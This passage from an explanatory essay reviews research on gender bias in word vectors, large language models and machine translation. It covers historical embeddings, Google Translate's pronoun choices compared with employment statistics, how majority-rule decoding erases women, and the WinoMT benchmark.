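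Hal Daumé, who works on language technology, objected to the claim that removing bias damages meaning. In a comment on the blog post, he accepted that "doctor" correlates with men but did not see how "male" could be part of what the word means. Bryson replied that they had used "meaning" to refer to the expectations people have about a word's use, and conceded that it might be going too far to say that all bias is meaning. Daumé's objection is strong in the case of translation. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" does not give the doctor's gender, so a translation that left gender out would lose nothing, and an association with men could only help the system guess.

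When Caliskan and colleagues ran their 50 occupations through Google Translate in 2016, it guessed "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter, and the vector scores predicted almost perfectly which pronoun would appear. The scores are graded but the pronoun is either "he" or "she", so an occupation with 40 per cent women and one with 2 per cent can both come out as "he" every time.

### Vectors from each decade of the twentieth century

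If text reflects who does which job, text from earlier decades should reflect who did those jobs then. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, using a separate set of word vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990, learned from books and other American writing of the period. They measured how much closer each occupation was to words for women than to words for men, and compared the results with US census data.

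The gender scores correlated with the share of women in each occupation in every decade. The correlation was much weaker than the 0.90 in the earlier study, and in the weakest decade it accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation. But a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women whichever decade the text came from. As women entered more of these occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average score moved towards the female side. In every decade, though, an occupation with equal numbers of men and women was still closer to the words for men.

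Systems that learn from text written in different periods will therefore mix old proportions with new ones. Suppose half of a collection comes from a time when women were 10 per cent of doctors and half from a time when they were 50 per cent, and writers in both periods mentioned women doctors in proportion to their numbers. Women will be 30 per cent of the doctors mentioned in the collection, which is wrong for both periods. Doubling the collection by adding text from the later period would raise the figure only to 40 per cent.

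Word vectors trained on old text also reflect the opinions of the time. The adjectives most closely associated with women in the 1910 vectors included "charming", "delicate" and "dreamy", and those in 1990 included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". Garg and colleagues found the sharpest change between the 1960s and the 1970s, when the women's movement in the United States was at its height.

Newer models can absorb the biases of a period in the same way. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues fine-tuned three large language models, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. They used 593 popular novels, mostly bestsellers, and made a separate version of each model for every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They then had each version complete sentences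 such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". Women held 8 per cent of the leadership roles in the completions from the 1950s versions and 22 per cent in those from the 2010s versions. These figures describe the roles women held in fiction, not in actual employment.

### Jobs, or stereotypes about jobs

Word vectors may correlate with employment figures because text reflects people's beliefs about jobs, which are roughly accurate, rather than employment itself. Garg and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations using stereotype ratings for some of their occupations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had rated how strongly people associate each job with men or women.

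An earlier version, *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017), reports the most direct test. Taken alone, the ratings accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the gender scores of vectors learned from Google News, and women's actual share of each job accounted for 41 per cent. The researchers then entered both into one regression:

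score = *a* + *b* × stereotype rating + *c* × actual share

The coefficient *b* measures how the score changes with the rating among jobs with the same share of women, and *c* measures how it changes with the share among jobs with the same rating. The ratings remained strongly significant (*p* below 0.00001), but the actual shares did not (*p* above 0.2). After accounting for how feminine people thought a job was, the researchers could not reliably detect any further relationship between its score and its share of women.

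The 2018 article supports the same conclusion with a different analysis. Garg and colleagues predicted each job's vector score from its share of women and recorded the error. They did the same for the stereotype ratings. The two sets of errors correlated at 0.81, so when a job's vector was more feminine than predicted from its share of women, people usually also rated the job as more feminine than predicted.

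This is good evidence that text contains stereotypes beyond the facts of employment, but it doesn't show that employment has no influence. A regression can't easily separate two predictors that overlap heavily, and beliefs about jobs can be very close to the facts. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked 30 Americans who usually does each of 12 jobs, and the answers correlated at 0.95 with labour statistics. The stereotype ratings also had an advantage in the regression because the raters judged the same single words that the vectors represent. Census categories had to be matched to those words by hand, and a loose match weakens any relationship with employment shares.

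The strength of the correlation can vary. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) compared vectors for 62 occupations, learned from Wikipedia and newswire reports, with official UK employment statistics. The correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. International news in English is an imperfect guide to the British workforce. Some job titles also have other meanings, and a single vector of this kind has to cover them all. "Secretary" ranked as one of the most male occupations, probably because news reports so often mention secretaries of state.

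The proportions in text can differ from those in the workforce even when the two are very highly correlated. The invented figures below give the percentage of women in each of three jobs, in the workforce and in two collections of text.

| Job | Workforce | Text that under-represents women | Text that exaggerates differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Evenly split | 50 | 25 | 50 |
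| Mostly female | 90 | 45 | 100 |

Both collections correlate perfectly with the workforce, because each set of figures rises in a straight line with the real one. Yet women are a minority in every job in one collection, and are absent from the mostly male job in the other. Correlation measures whether jobs are in the right order and suitably spaced, but not whether the overall level is right. Word vectors have no overall level to compare with the workforce, so Garg and colleagues had to fit a line to the census figures to express their historical scores as percentages.

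The word-vector studies therefore suggest that text reflects both the world and people's beliefs about it closely enough for a program to tell which jobs employ more women. The studies don't show that a system trained on that text will mention women in proportion to their share of the workers in each job.

### What current language models do

The vectors in these studies give each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas a current language model calculates a new list for every sentence the word appears in. Some of the older findings still hold for current models. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that, in four large language models, the internal vector for a first name tracks the share of women among people with that name.

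The models' output matches employment statistics less closely. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek et al., 2023) reports an early test of four models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. The models were three to six times more likely to choose the job that fitted the stereotype for the pronoun's gender. Their choices agreed better with people's perceptions than with official job statistics, and were more skewed by gender than either.

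Later models often write about more women than labour statistics would suggest, but their output still follows occupational stereotypes. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write story openings about people in 106 occupations. Women were at least 80 per cent of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only 5. But for all ten models, the ranking of jobs from most male to most female matched human stereotype ratings from a study published in 2003 more closely than it matched recent US labour statistics.

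Chen and colleagues suspected that the extra women came from the training that companies give a model after it has learned from raw text. One reason was that GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, made 82 per cent of its main characters men. This comparison is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, instead followed a single model, OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. The team asked each copy for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the workers' gender.

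Each stage of later training made the model write about women more often. Compared with the original model, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times as high after a last stage that rewarded correct solutions to checkable tasks. If half the people the original model wrote about in a job were women, the final model's share would be about 76 per cent. The final model wrote about a higher share of women than actually work in these jobs in the United States, except in heavily male-dominated ones, and the original model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

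The example answers do not explain the change. They contain only 7.7 per cent more words for women than for men, and most of the 15 occupations appear in them mainly with men. This weakens the defence that a model merely reflects its data, because the output shifted a long way in a direction that simple counts of the data would not predict.

Models also exaggerate the difference between male and female jobs. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, invent more than 1.5 million people in 41 American occupations. The models mostly gave each occupation one dominant gender. This is close to *majority rule*, always giving the most probable answer, much as beam search does with pronouns.

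Kazemi and colleagues found that models write about men in jobs and household roles more often than their answers about who does that work would suggest. They surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1. The answers of the five general-purpose models correlated at 0.81, on average, with those of people in the country concerned. When the researchers asked for a film, podcast or video about someone in the same role, the share of men rose from about 44 per cent in the answers to 66 per cent. For cooks, it rose from about 16 to 79 per cent. The lower figures are approximate because the researchers converted them from answers such as "most often done by women".

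The studies in which models wrote about too many women used English, so they don't necessarily contradict the increase in men. Kazemi and colleagues found only small shifts towards men for India, Kenya and Nigeria when they wrote the requests in English. The shift was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no such effect in Hausa.

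## Google Translate compared with who does each job

On November 27, 2017, the writer Alex Shams posted screenshots of Turkish sentences that Google Translate had translated into English, all with the genderless pronoun "o". Google Translate used "he" for an engineer, a doctor and a hard-working person, and "she" for a cook, a nurse and a lazy person. Taika Dahlbom posted similar results for Finnish job titles the next day, according to Mashable's *Google Translate might have a gender problem* (2017). A Google spokesperson told Mashable that the system learned patterns from many millions of translations on the web, that the company was "not happy with" some of the results, and that computer science had not yet solved the problem.

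Quartz published a longer list of translations from Turkish. Of its 25 jobs and roles, 20 came out as "he" and four (teacher, nurse, nanny and singer) as "she", while "police" became "he-she". Some of the choices fit a stereotype, but the secretary, the hairdresser, the florist and the belly dancer were all "he", which looks more like a masculine default. A small change in wording could also change the pronoun, as when the system produced "she is beautiful" but "he is very beautiful".

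Quartz partly defended Google by saying that its algorithm only reflected a bias already present in human language. People often stretch this defence to mean that the output reflects the world, since most engineers are men and most nurses are women. Sentences picked by journalists aren't enough to test that claim, but a researcher can test it by translating hundreds of job titles and comparing the results with government figures on the share of women in each occupation.

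### A thousand occupations in twelve languages

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, made this comparison on a large scale. They took 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, excluding those that reveal gender, such as "waitress". They put each title into a fixed sentence meaning "he or she is a ..." in 12 languages, including Turkish ("o bir ..."), Finnish ("hän on ...") and Hungarian ("ő egy ..."). In April 2018 they translated the sentences into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns.

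Of the translations, 58.9 per cent used a masculine pronoun, 11.8 per cent a feminine one and 15.9 per cent a neutral one. The researchers could not identify a pronoun in the remaining 13 per cent or so. Women's share of US workers in the listed occupations averaged 41.3 per cent.

Comparing the feminine share of translations, 11.8 per cent, with women's share of the occupations, 41.3 per cent, overstates the gap, because the first figure counts neutral and failed translations in its total. Among translations with a gendered pronoun, about 17 per cent were feminine. In its statistical test, the paper also gives a lower average for women's share of the occupations, 35.9 per cent. Even using these two figures, which make the gap smallest, the feminine share of translations was less than half of women's share of the occupations.

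The results by field show where Google Translate's output differed from the gender makeup of the workforce. All figures are percentages, and the translations not shown were neutral or had no identifiable pronoun.

| Field | Women among US workers | Feminine translations | Masculine translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 16.2 | 2.3 | 72.7 |
| Computing and mathematics | 25.5 | 4.2 | 66.1 |
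| Life, physical and social science | 47.4 | 5.9 | 73.3 |
| Legal | 52.8 | 11.9 | 72.6 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 75.0 | 22.7 | 51.7 |
| Healthcare support | 87.1 | 25.0 | 43.8 |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0 | 8.6 | 61.9 |

For science, technology, engineering and mathematics together, 71.6 per cent of the translations were masculine and 4.2 per cent feminine. Healthcare was among the most balanced fields, at 49.6 per cent masculine and 23.3 per cent feminine, but women do at least three quarters of those jobs in the United States, so a translator that followed the workforce would have used "she" for most of them. In construction, the share of translations using "she" was higher than women's share of the jobs. Google Translate favoured "he" heavily in every field and adjusted only a little for the job, so it did not enlarge every existing gap.

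Prates and his co-authors also reported no correlation between the share of women in a job and the share of feminine translations, but their evidence doesn't support that. Their statistical test compared two averages. It showed that "she" was too rare overall, but it couldn't show whether jobs with a higher share of women got more feminine translations. The paper's own table of 22 occupational categories suggests that they did to some extent, since the two shares correlate at about 0.75 across categories. The correlation for individual jobs would probably be lower, because averaging hides much of the variation within categories. But a positive relationship fits the finding by Caliskan and colleagues that word vectors predicted Google's pronouns well.

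The overall figures also combine languages with very different results. Of the translations from Finnish, 34.4 per cent were feminine and 56.6 per cent masculine, and the shares for Hungarian were almost the same. For healthcare jobs in those two languages, "she" was significantly more common than "he". Quartz's statement that Google rendered Finnish "hän" as "he" was therefore too broad. Only 2.7 per cent of the translations from Turkish and 3.8 per cent of those from Malay were feminine. The feminine share for Estonian, a close relative of Finnish, was half the Finnish share.

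Of the translations from Basque, 58.6 per cent were neutral, 5.5 per cent masculine and 0.4 per cent feminine. In more than a third of cases, the researchers found no pronoun. This is weak evidence that Google treated Basque more fairly, because the Basque template, "... bat da", contains no pronoun, so the English translation was less likely to include one.

The study has other weak points. It uses American statistics to judge translations from Yoruba, Japanese and ten other languages. The Bureau gives no figures for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, so the researchers used the category average for each of these, which may be far from the true figure for a particular job. They also counted each job title once, however many people hold it, so a setter of paper-goods machines counts as much as a physician. Factory and other production jobs supply 264 of the 1,019 titles.

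Google Translate did no better in two later tests that used local employment figures. In *Examining Covert Gender Bias*, Ciora, Iren and Alikhani (2021) translated 1,617 Turkish job titles with four commercial systems. The share of feminine pronouns was 1.1 per cent for Google, 1.2 for Amazon, 3.8 for Microsoft and 5.1 for Systran. Women made up about 32 per cent of the workforce in Turkey and 47 per cent in the United States. All four shares are so far below both figures that the choice of country hardly affects the comparison.

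The second test, *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, compared translations from Basque with records from the Basque public employment service. Google's choice of masculine or feminine forms in Spanish correlated at 0.39 with the actual shares of men and women in each job, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation. All 15 systems in the study used masculine forms too often. Women hold 96.5 per cent of housekeeping jobs in the region, but the systems on average made "housekeeper" masculine in roughly 85 per cent of cases, about 24 times men's share of those jobs. A Spanish masculine noun can also refer to a person of unknown gender, so it is weaker evidence than an English "he" that a system treated the person as male.

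The skew towards "he" extends beyond job titles. *Translate With Care* found that Google Translate used "he" 75 per cent of the time and "she" 19 per cent in ambiguous sentences about topics such as intelligence, wealth and leadership.

### Why the more accurate rule fails every woman

Prates and colleagues wrote that the prominence of "he" was "yet lacking a clear justification". Arithmetic partly explains it. Suppose there are 1,000 doctors, 400 of them women, and somebody writes "o bir doktor" about each one. The translator must output "he" or "she" with no other information about the person.

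If it always answers "he", it is right for the 600 men, or 60 per cent of the time. If it instead answers "he" at random 60 per cent of the time and "she" 40 per cent, it would be right for 360 of the 600 men (60 per cent) and 160 of the 400 women (40 per cent). That makes 520 correct answers, or 52 per cent.

The same holds for any job in which one gender is in the majority. Let *p* be the share of men and *h* the share of the time that the translator says "he". The proportion of correct answers is

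*hp* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + *h*(2*p* − 1)

If men are the majority, 2*p* − 1 is positive, so every increase in *h* makes the translator more accurate. Accuracy is highest when *h* is 1, even if men are only 51 per cent of the workers. Under this majority rule, a group that makes up 60 per cent of the data makes up 100 per cent of the output.

The errors, however, fall on different people.

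| How the translator chooses | Right, of 1,000 | Men given "she", of 600 | Women given "he", of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| "He" 60 per cent of the time | 520 | 240 | 240 |
| "He" half the time | 500 | 300 | 200 |

Majority rule makes 80 fewer mistakes than guessing in proportion. It misgenders 240 fewer men but 160 more women, so it is wrong about every woman and no man. A developer who counts only total mistakes will prefer it, even with no prejudice against women doctors. A coin toss makes the most mistakes, but it is the only one of the three methods that gives men and women the same chance of getting the right pronoun.

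Majority rule can also work against men, since it makes every nurse "she" if most nurses are women. Applied to the actual workforce, it would have produced "she" for most healthcare jobs, so it cannot explain Google's results by itself. It can explain them if women make up a smaller share of the people mentioned in the training text than of the people doing the work. For example, if women hold 90 per cent of the posts in a job but are 45 per cent of the people mentioned, "he" is the more probable pronoun in the text, and majority rule uses it every time.

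### Three "optimal" translators for Hungarian

A translator that gives one fixed answer per job can't match a workforce that is 60 per cent male, because its output for that job must be either 0 or 100 per cent male. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, thought it unfair to blame Google Translate for this mismatch, so they compared it with the best result such a system could achieve.

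In April 2020, they translated 742 Hungarian job titles in sentences of the form "ő egy ...". Google had begun to offer both genders for single sentences, so they used its document translation service, which still gave one pronoun. They defined three "optimal" translators. Two of these chose the pronoun of the gender that held more of the posts in each job, one using the 2011 Hungarian census and the other using US employment statistics from the same year.

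The third followed public opinion, which the researchers measured by surveying an online sample of 1,000 people representing Hungarian adults. They divided 100 of the occupations into five groups, and 200 people rated the occupations in each group from 1 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). The researchers gave emphatic answers more weight, counting "very masculine" five times as much as "somewhat masculine". Carpenter scored 98 per cent masculine.

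To score a translation, they counted the percentage of workers whom the pronoun did not fit. If women hold 60 per cent of the posts in a job, "she" has an error of 40 points and "he" an error of 60. The bias score compares the translator's error, *E*ₜ, with the smallest error possible, *E*ₒ:

*B* = (*E*ₜ − *E*ₒ) / *E*ₒ

For a job in which 60 per cent of workers are women, choosing "he" gives a score of (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5, and choosing "she" gives 0. Google Translate used "he" for statisticians, 73 per cent of whom are women in Hungary, which gives 1.7. When Google's pronoun didn't match the majority gender in the census, the median score was 1.01, which corresponds to a job with about two thirds of its workers of the other gender. Scores rise steeply in very segregated jobs, reaching as high as 173, so a few jobs can greatly raise an average. The building industry had the highest average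 of any sector because Google used "she" for jobs done mostly by men.

The simple percentage of wrong pronouns is easier to interpret. In the table, a job counts as feminine if the reference point gives women, or perceived femininity, the larger share.

| Reference point | Jobs with the wrong pronoun | Feminine jobs given "he" | Masculine jobs given "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% | 67% | 14% |
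| US statistics | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian survey | 20% | about 50% | 4.5% |

Google Translate made mistakes against both genders, but mostly against women. When its pronouns were checked against the census, 77 per cent of the wrong ones were "he" where "she" was the better choice. When they were checked against the survey, 17 of the 20 errors were of this kind.

The published percentages imply that women were the majority in about 40 per cent of the jobs by the Hungarian census and about 43 per cent by the US statistics. A program that always answered "he" would have been wrong for those jobs. Google Translate, which used "she" for 21 per cent of the titles, was wrong for 35 per cent of the jobs by the Hungarian figures, which is slightly better than always answering "he", and for 44 per cent by the US figures, which is no better.

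Farkas and Németh also concluded that the translations were closer to people's perceptions than to employment. For the 100 jobs in the survey, Google's pronoun differed from public opinion in 20 cases and from the census in 30. They suggest that this is because texts record how people see jobs, and because perceptions change later than the workforce does. The respondents' explanations support the distinction between perceptions and statistics. Only 20 per cent said they had judged by the numbers of men and women in the job, and most of the others had considered the personality or physical abilities it required.

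This finding agrees with the word-vector research by Garg and colleagues, but it has a weakness. The 17 errors were about half of the jobs that the public saw as feminine, so there were only about 34 such jobs on the list, even though the researchers had tried to choose male- and female-dominated jobs in equal numbers. Any translator that favours "he" will do better against a measure that counts fewer jobs as feminine, even if it has learned nothing about particular occupations. Some of Google Translate's apparent closeness to public opinion may come from this shared lean towards men.

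The pronouns also depended on details unrelated to gender. In some of the Hungarian sentences, Google's pronoun changed when the researchers used a capital letter or dropped the optional article "egy". Adding an adjective usually made "he" more common. The share of "she" fell from 21 per cent to 16 per cent with "good" and to 9 per cent with "very bad". Ciora and colleagues found the same in Turkish, where adding "very bad" to "intensive-care nurse" changed the pronoun from "she" to "he". Employment statistics can't explain this, since there is no reason to think that very bad nurses are mostly men. Because the results are so sensitive to wording, a study with a single sentence template, such as that of Prates and colleagues, gives only a rough measure of what users would see.

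### Which proportion should a translator match?

The error percentages above depend on a *reference point*, the distribution used to judge a translator's pronouns. Farkas and Németh's choice is open to objection because their optimal translator follows majority rule. In the earlier example, it gives "he" to all 1,000 doctors, although 400 of them are women, and scores 0 for bias.

The researchers also describe another optimal translator, which would choose pronouns at random in proportion to the workforce. They set it aside because Google Translate gives the same answer every time. Their formula would give this translator a worse score than majority rule. On average it misgenders 48 per cent of the doctors, against a minimum of 40, so its bias score is (48 − 40) / 40 = 0.2. Because the formula gives a lower score to a translator that produces no women doctors than to one that produces the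 right number, it measures avoidable error, which is useful to know but isn't what most people mean by bias.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, tested translation from Korean into English with 4,236 sentences that gave no clue to a person's gender. They built the sentences from 735 occupations and 324 expressions of praise or criticism. For such sentences, they recommend using each gender as equally as possible or, better, a neutral phrase such as "the person". Their stated aim is "avoiding a hasty guess", not mechanical equality, and they do not ask for training text to be half about women.

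Their index rewards neutral wording most. With *p*_w, *p*_m and *p*_n as the shares of feminine, masculine and neutral translations, the score for a set of sentences is

*P* = √(*p*_w × *p*_m + *p*_n)

A translator scores 1 if its translations are always neutral and 0 if it always uses "he". An even split between "he" and "she" scores √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. Google Translate averaged 0.30 over seven sets of sentences, and two Korean services, Papago and Kakao, averaged 0.25 and 0.12.

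A higher score does not necessarily mean less stereotyping. A translator that uses "she" for the half of the jobs that people see as feminine and "he" for the rest will score 0.5, the same as one that chooses at random for each sentence. Cho and colleagues recognise this and distinguish *volume bias*, which comes from the greater number of men in the text, from *social bias*, which comes from prejudices about particular jobs and traits. The two correspond roughly to a masculine default and a stereotyped choice. Social bias can partly offset volume bias in the totals, and the researchers thought this had helped Google's score. Google used "she" more often than Kakao did, but for jobs such as hairdresser and fashion designer.

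Their results also give a reason to doubt that any employment figure could account for the output. For the same jobs and descriptions, 20 per cent of Google's translations were feminine when the Korean used an informal pronoun, but none were when it used a formal expression meaning "that person". The researchers suspect that formal writing, such as news and technical reports, mentions men more.

Farkas and Németh reject a 50:50 split as the benchmark because most occupations don't have equal numbers of men and women, and a translator that departs from 50:50 may only be reflecting that. They define bias as amplifying the segregation that already exists. A researcher who accepts this definition must still choose which society's employment statistics to use. Hungarian sentences describe Hungarian workers, but much of the training text was probably written in English. The two sets of statistics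 gave error rates of 35 and 44 per cent.

Prates and colleagues assume that a translation tool "should reflect at most the inequality existent in society", so its share of "he" may be lower than men's share of jobs, but not higher. They also favour keeping a text neutral where English allows it. However, their test detects only an excess of masculine pronouns, so a tool that called every nurse "she" would pass, even though some nurses are men.

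The doctor example shows how much the verdict depends on the reference point.

| Output for doctors, 60% of them men | An even split | The workforce | No more male than the workforce | Farkas and Németh's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" half the time | Passes | Fails | Passes | 0.25 |
| "He" 60 per cent of the time | Fails | Passes | Passes | 0.20 |
| Always "he" | Fails | Fails | Fails | 0 |

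Some researchers would reject all four columns because, in their view, a translator that supplies a gender missing from the source has added something, even if its choice matches the statistics. Johnson's definition of bias in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* has the same consequence. On this view, neither 50 nor 60 per cent is the right share of "he", because the translator should not guess.

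This last position arguably best describes what a translation is for, because a reader will take the pronoun as information about a particular person. But advice not to guess is hard to follow when a system must return one natural English sentence. The system needs to be able to use neutral wording, offer alternatives or find the person's gender elsewhere in the text.

If the translator has to guess a pronoun, both targets have drawbacks. An even split would give the wrong pronoun to about half of all nurses and half of all builders, which users would notice at once. Matching the proportion of women and men in each job would reduce errors in very segregated jobs but would build past exclusion into the target. If employers had kept women to 10 per cent of a profession, a translator could use "she" one time in ten and count as unbiased while reproducing that historical bias. Cho and colleagues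 acknowledge this tension, writing that in some sense "a well-biased translator is a well-performing translator".

Employment statistics can be used to test the claim that a translation system only reflects the world. They are less useful as a target, because they don't determine which pronoun a sentence should have. For Google Translate between 2018 and 2021, the claim was false whether its output was compared with figures from the United States, Hungary or Turkey.

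### What the model adds to the data

Developers choose how to build and run a model, and some of their choices make an existing bias worse. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, an essay in the journal *Patterns*, Hooker (2021) criticises the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its data and does no harm of its own. A weaker defence of the translator relies on this belief. It holds that the translator may mirror its training text, even if the text misrepresents the workforce, and that the fault would then lie with the people who wrote the text.

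A translation system that always chooses the more common pronoun can underrepresent women even more than its training data does. Suppose that women are 40 per cent of doctors, but only 20 per cent of the sentences about doctors use "she", so the system always uses "he". Half of the 40-point gap between the translations and the profession comes from what people wrote, and the other half comes from how the system picks a pronoun.

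Experiments by Roberts and colleagues come close to isolating the second half. Using fully trained models and the same training data, they switched from sampling words at random, according to their probabilities, to beam search. The switch pushed the output towards masculine pronouns, which were more common in the training text, in translations into English from both French and German.

Hooker's argument affects how to fix bias as well as who is to blame for it. If bias is only a data problem, the natural solution is to correct the data, for instance by giving some examples more weight. She points out that this is expensive, because developers have to know in advance which characteristic is causing the trouble and need complete labels for it and for everything that can stand in for it. For a translator, that would mean knowing the gender of the people mentioned in hundreds of millions of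 sentence pairs. Changing the model's design may cost less.

But changing the design can't restore what the text leaves out. In the example above, a translator that chose pronouns at random, in the proportions found in the text, would use "she" for 20 per cent of doctors, still only half of women's share of the profession. It would also choose the wrong pronoun for individual doctors more often than a translator that always used "he".

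Developers can also make a translation model more biased without noticing when they simplify it to run faster. Companies usually check the simplified model with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. But BLEU is not sensitive to gender bias, according to *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a paper from a team at Facebook AI. Public competitions for fast translation systems typically use the same score, so they can miss the bias too.

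## Sentences that state the gender and are still mistranslated

In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the word "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. Yet *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives a machine translation into Spanish that calls her "el doctor", a male doctor. When a system turns the Turkish "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor", its defenders can say that the Turkish doesn't state the doctor's gender and the English has to, but that defence doesn't work here because the original sentence does state it.

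This is an *error*, because the source states the person's gender and the translation changes it. A system makes a *forced guess* when the source leaves the gender unstated but the target language requires one. The same sentence forces a guess about the nurse, because the English doesn't give the nurse's gender and Spanish requires either "la enfermera" or "el enfermero".

### From "her" to "la doctora"

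To translate the doctor's gender correctly, a system must first link the pronoun to the right person. English grammar largely determines who that is. The nurse would be the one helping, and if the nurse were helping herself, the pronoun would be "herself", so "her" must mean the doctor. People find such sentences easy and agree about 95 per cent of the time on who the pronoun refers to.

The system must then mark the gender on a noun that doesn't show it in English. Spanish needs "la doctora" instead of "el doctor", and German needs "die Ärztin" instead of "der Arzt". Because the article comes first, the system has to choose the doctor's gender with the first word of its translation, although the evidence is the eighth word of the English sentence. It can do this because it processes the whole sentence before it produces any of the translation.

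A correct Spanish translation begins "La doctora le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara", and the "le" before "ayudara" can mean either "him" or "her". If the translation uses "el doctor" instead, nothing else in the sentence shows that the doctor is a woman. In German the pronoun "ihr" would still be feminine, so a reader who saw "der Arzt" would think the nurse was being asked to help another woman.

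Historical bias helps explain why these errors tend to turn women doctors into men, but it doesn't excuse them. Human translators who read "her" normally write "la doctora", so the training text contains the correct pattern even if it mentions few women doctors. A system that had learned that text perfectly would translate this doctor's gender correctly.

### The WinoMT test

To measure how common such errors were, Stanovsky and colleagues combined two existing collections of English sentences, Winogender and WinoBias, into a test of 3,888 sentences called WinoMT. Each sentence mentions a person by role and includes a pronoun that refers to that person. Most also mention a second person, which makes it harder to tell whom the pronoun refers to. About 1,800 of the pronouns are masculine, about 1,800 feminine and 240 neutral. The test is also balanced between stereotyped roles, such as a female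 nurse, and counter-stereotyped ones, such as a male receptionist, based on US labour statistics.

The researchers translated the sentences into eight languages with grammatical gender: Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Arabic and German. They tested four commercial systems (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Systran) and two research models, one for French and one for German. Software matched each English noun with its translation and identified the gender from the translated word's form. Native speakers checked 100 translations for each system and language. They agreed with the software on 87 per cent of their judgements and with one another on 90 per cent.

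WinoMT has three measures. Accuracy is the percentage of translations that give the person the right gender. The other two are differences between F₁ scores. An F₁ score combines the share of women (or men) that a system translated with the right gender and the share of its feminine (or masculine) forms that were correct. The gender gap is the score for men minus the score for women. The stereotype gap is the score for stereotyped roles minus the score for counter-stereotyped ones. Google Translate's results in 2019 were as follows.

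| Target language | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| German | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 43.7 | 16.1 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 43.6 | 10.8 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 11.4 |

A program that ignored the pronouns and translated everybody as masculine would score about 47 per cent. Roughly half of the commercial systems' 31 scores were no better. The method exaggerates some of the failures, because it counts a translation as wrong if the scoring software can't find a gender, as can happen with the Italian article "l'", which is the same for men and women.

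The two gaps help distinguish a masculine default from a stereotyped choice. Microsoft's German translations had the highest accuracy in the study, 74.1 per cent, and no gender gap, but their stereotype gap was 30.2 points. The system did equally well for men and women overall but much worse for people in unexpected jobs. Systran's Arabic translations had a gender gap of 49.4 points and a stereotype gap of only 5.3, a pattern close to a plain masculine default.

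In another experiment, the researchers added adjectives whose stereotypes matched each person's gender. They put "pretty" before each woman's role and "handsome" before each man's, and Google's accuracy rose by 10.4 points in Spanish, 11.2 in Russian and 4.5 in Ukrainian. In one sentence, a janitor dislikes the baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google had translated the baker as "el panadero", a man, even though "she" states that the baker is a woman and Google correctly translated it as "ella". Adding "pretty", which only suggests a woman, changed the translation to "la panadera".

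These scores are out of date because they describe systems from 2019, but the test is still in use. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) extended it to Czech and Polish, and the Basque study of employment records also used a version of it.

### From templates to natural sentences

Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledged that artificial sentences might introduce their own biases and that developers could easily tune a system to do well on them. *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (2023) points out that WinoMT also covers only people whose gender a pronoun reveals. It also notes that a system which assigned gender at random would appear unbiased while being very poor at linking pronouns to people. Such a system's two gaps would be close to zero, so the gaps mean little without the accuracy score.

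The test also scores only one person per sentence. *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2023) found that methods for correcting the doctor's gender also affect the translation of the other person, whose gender is unstated. A developer could therefore raise the WinoMT score by translating more people as feminine, including some whose gender the text doesn't indicate.

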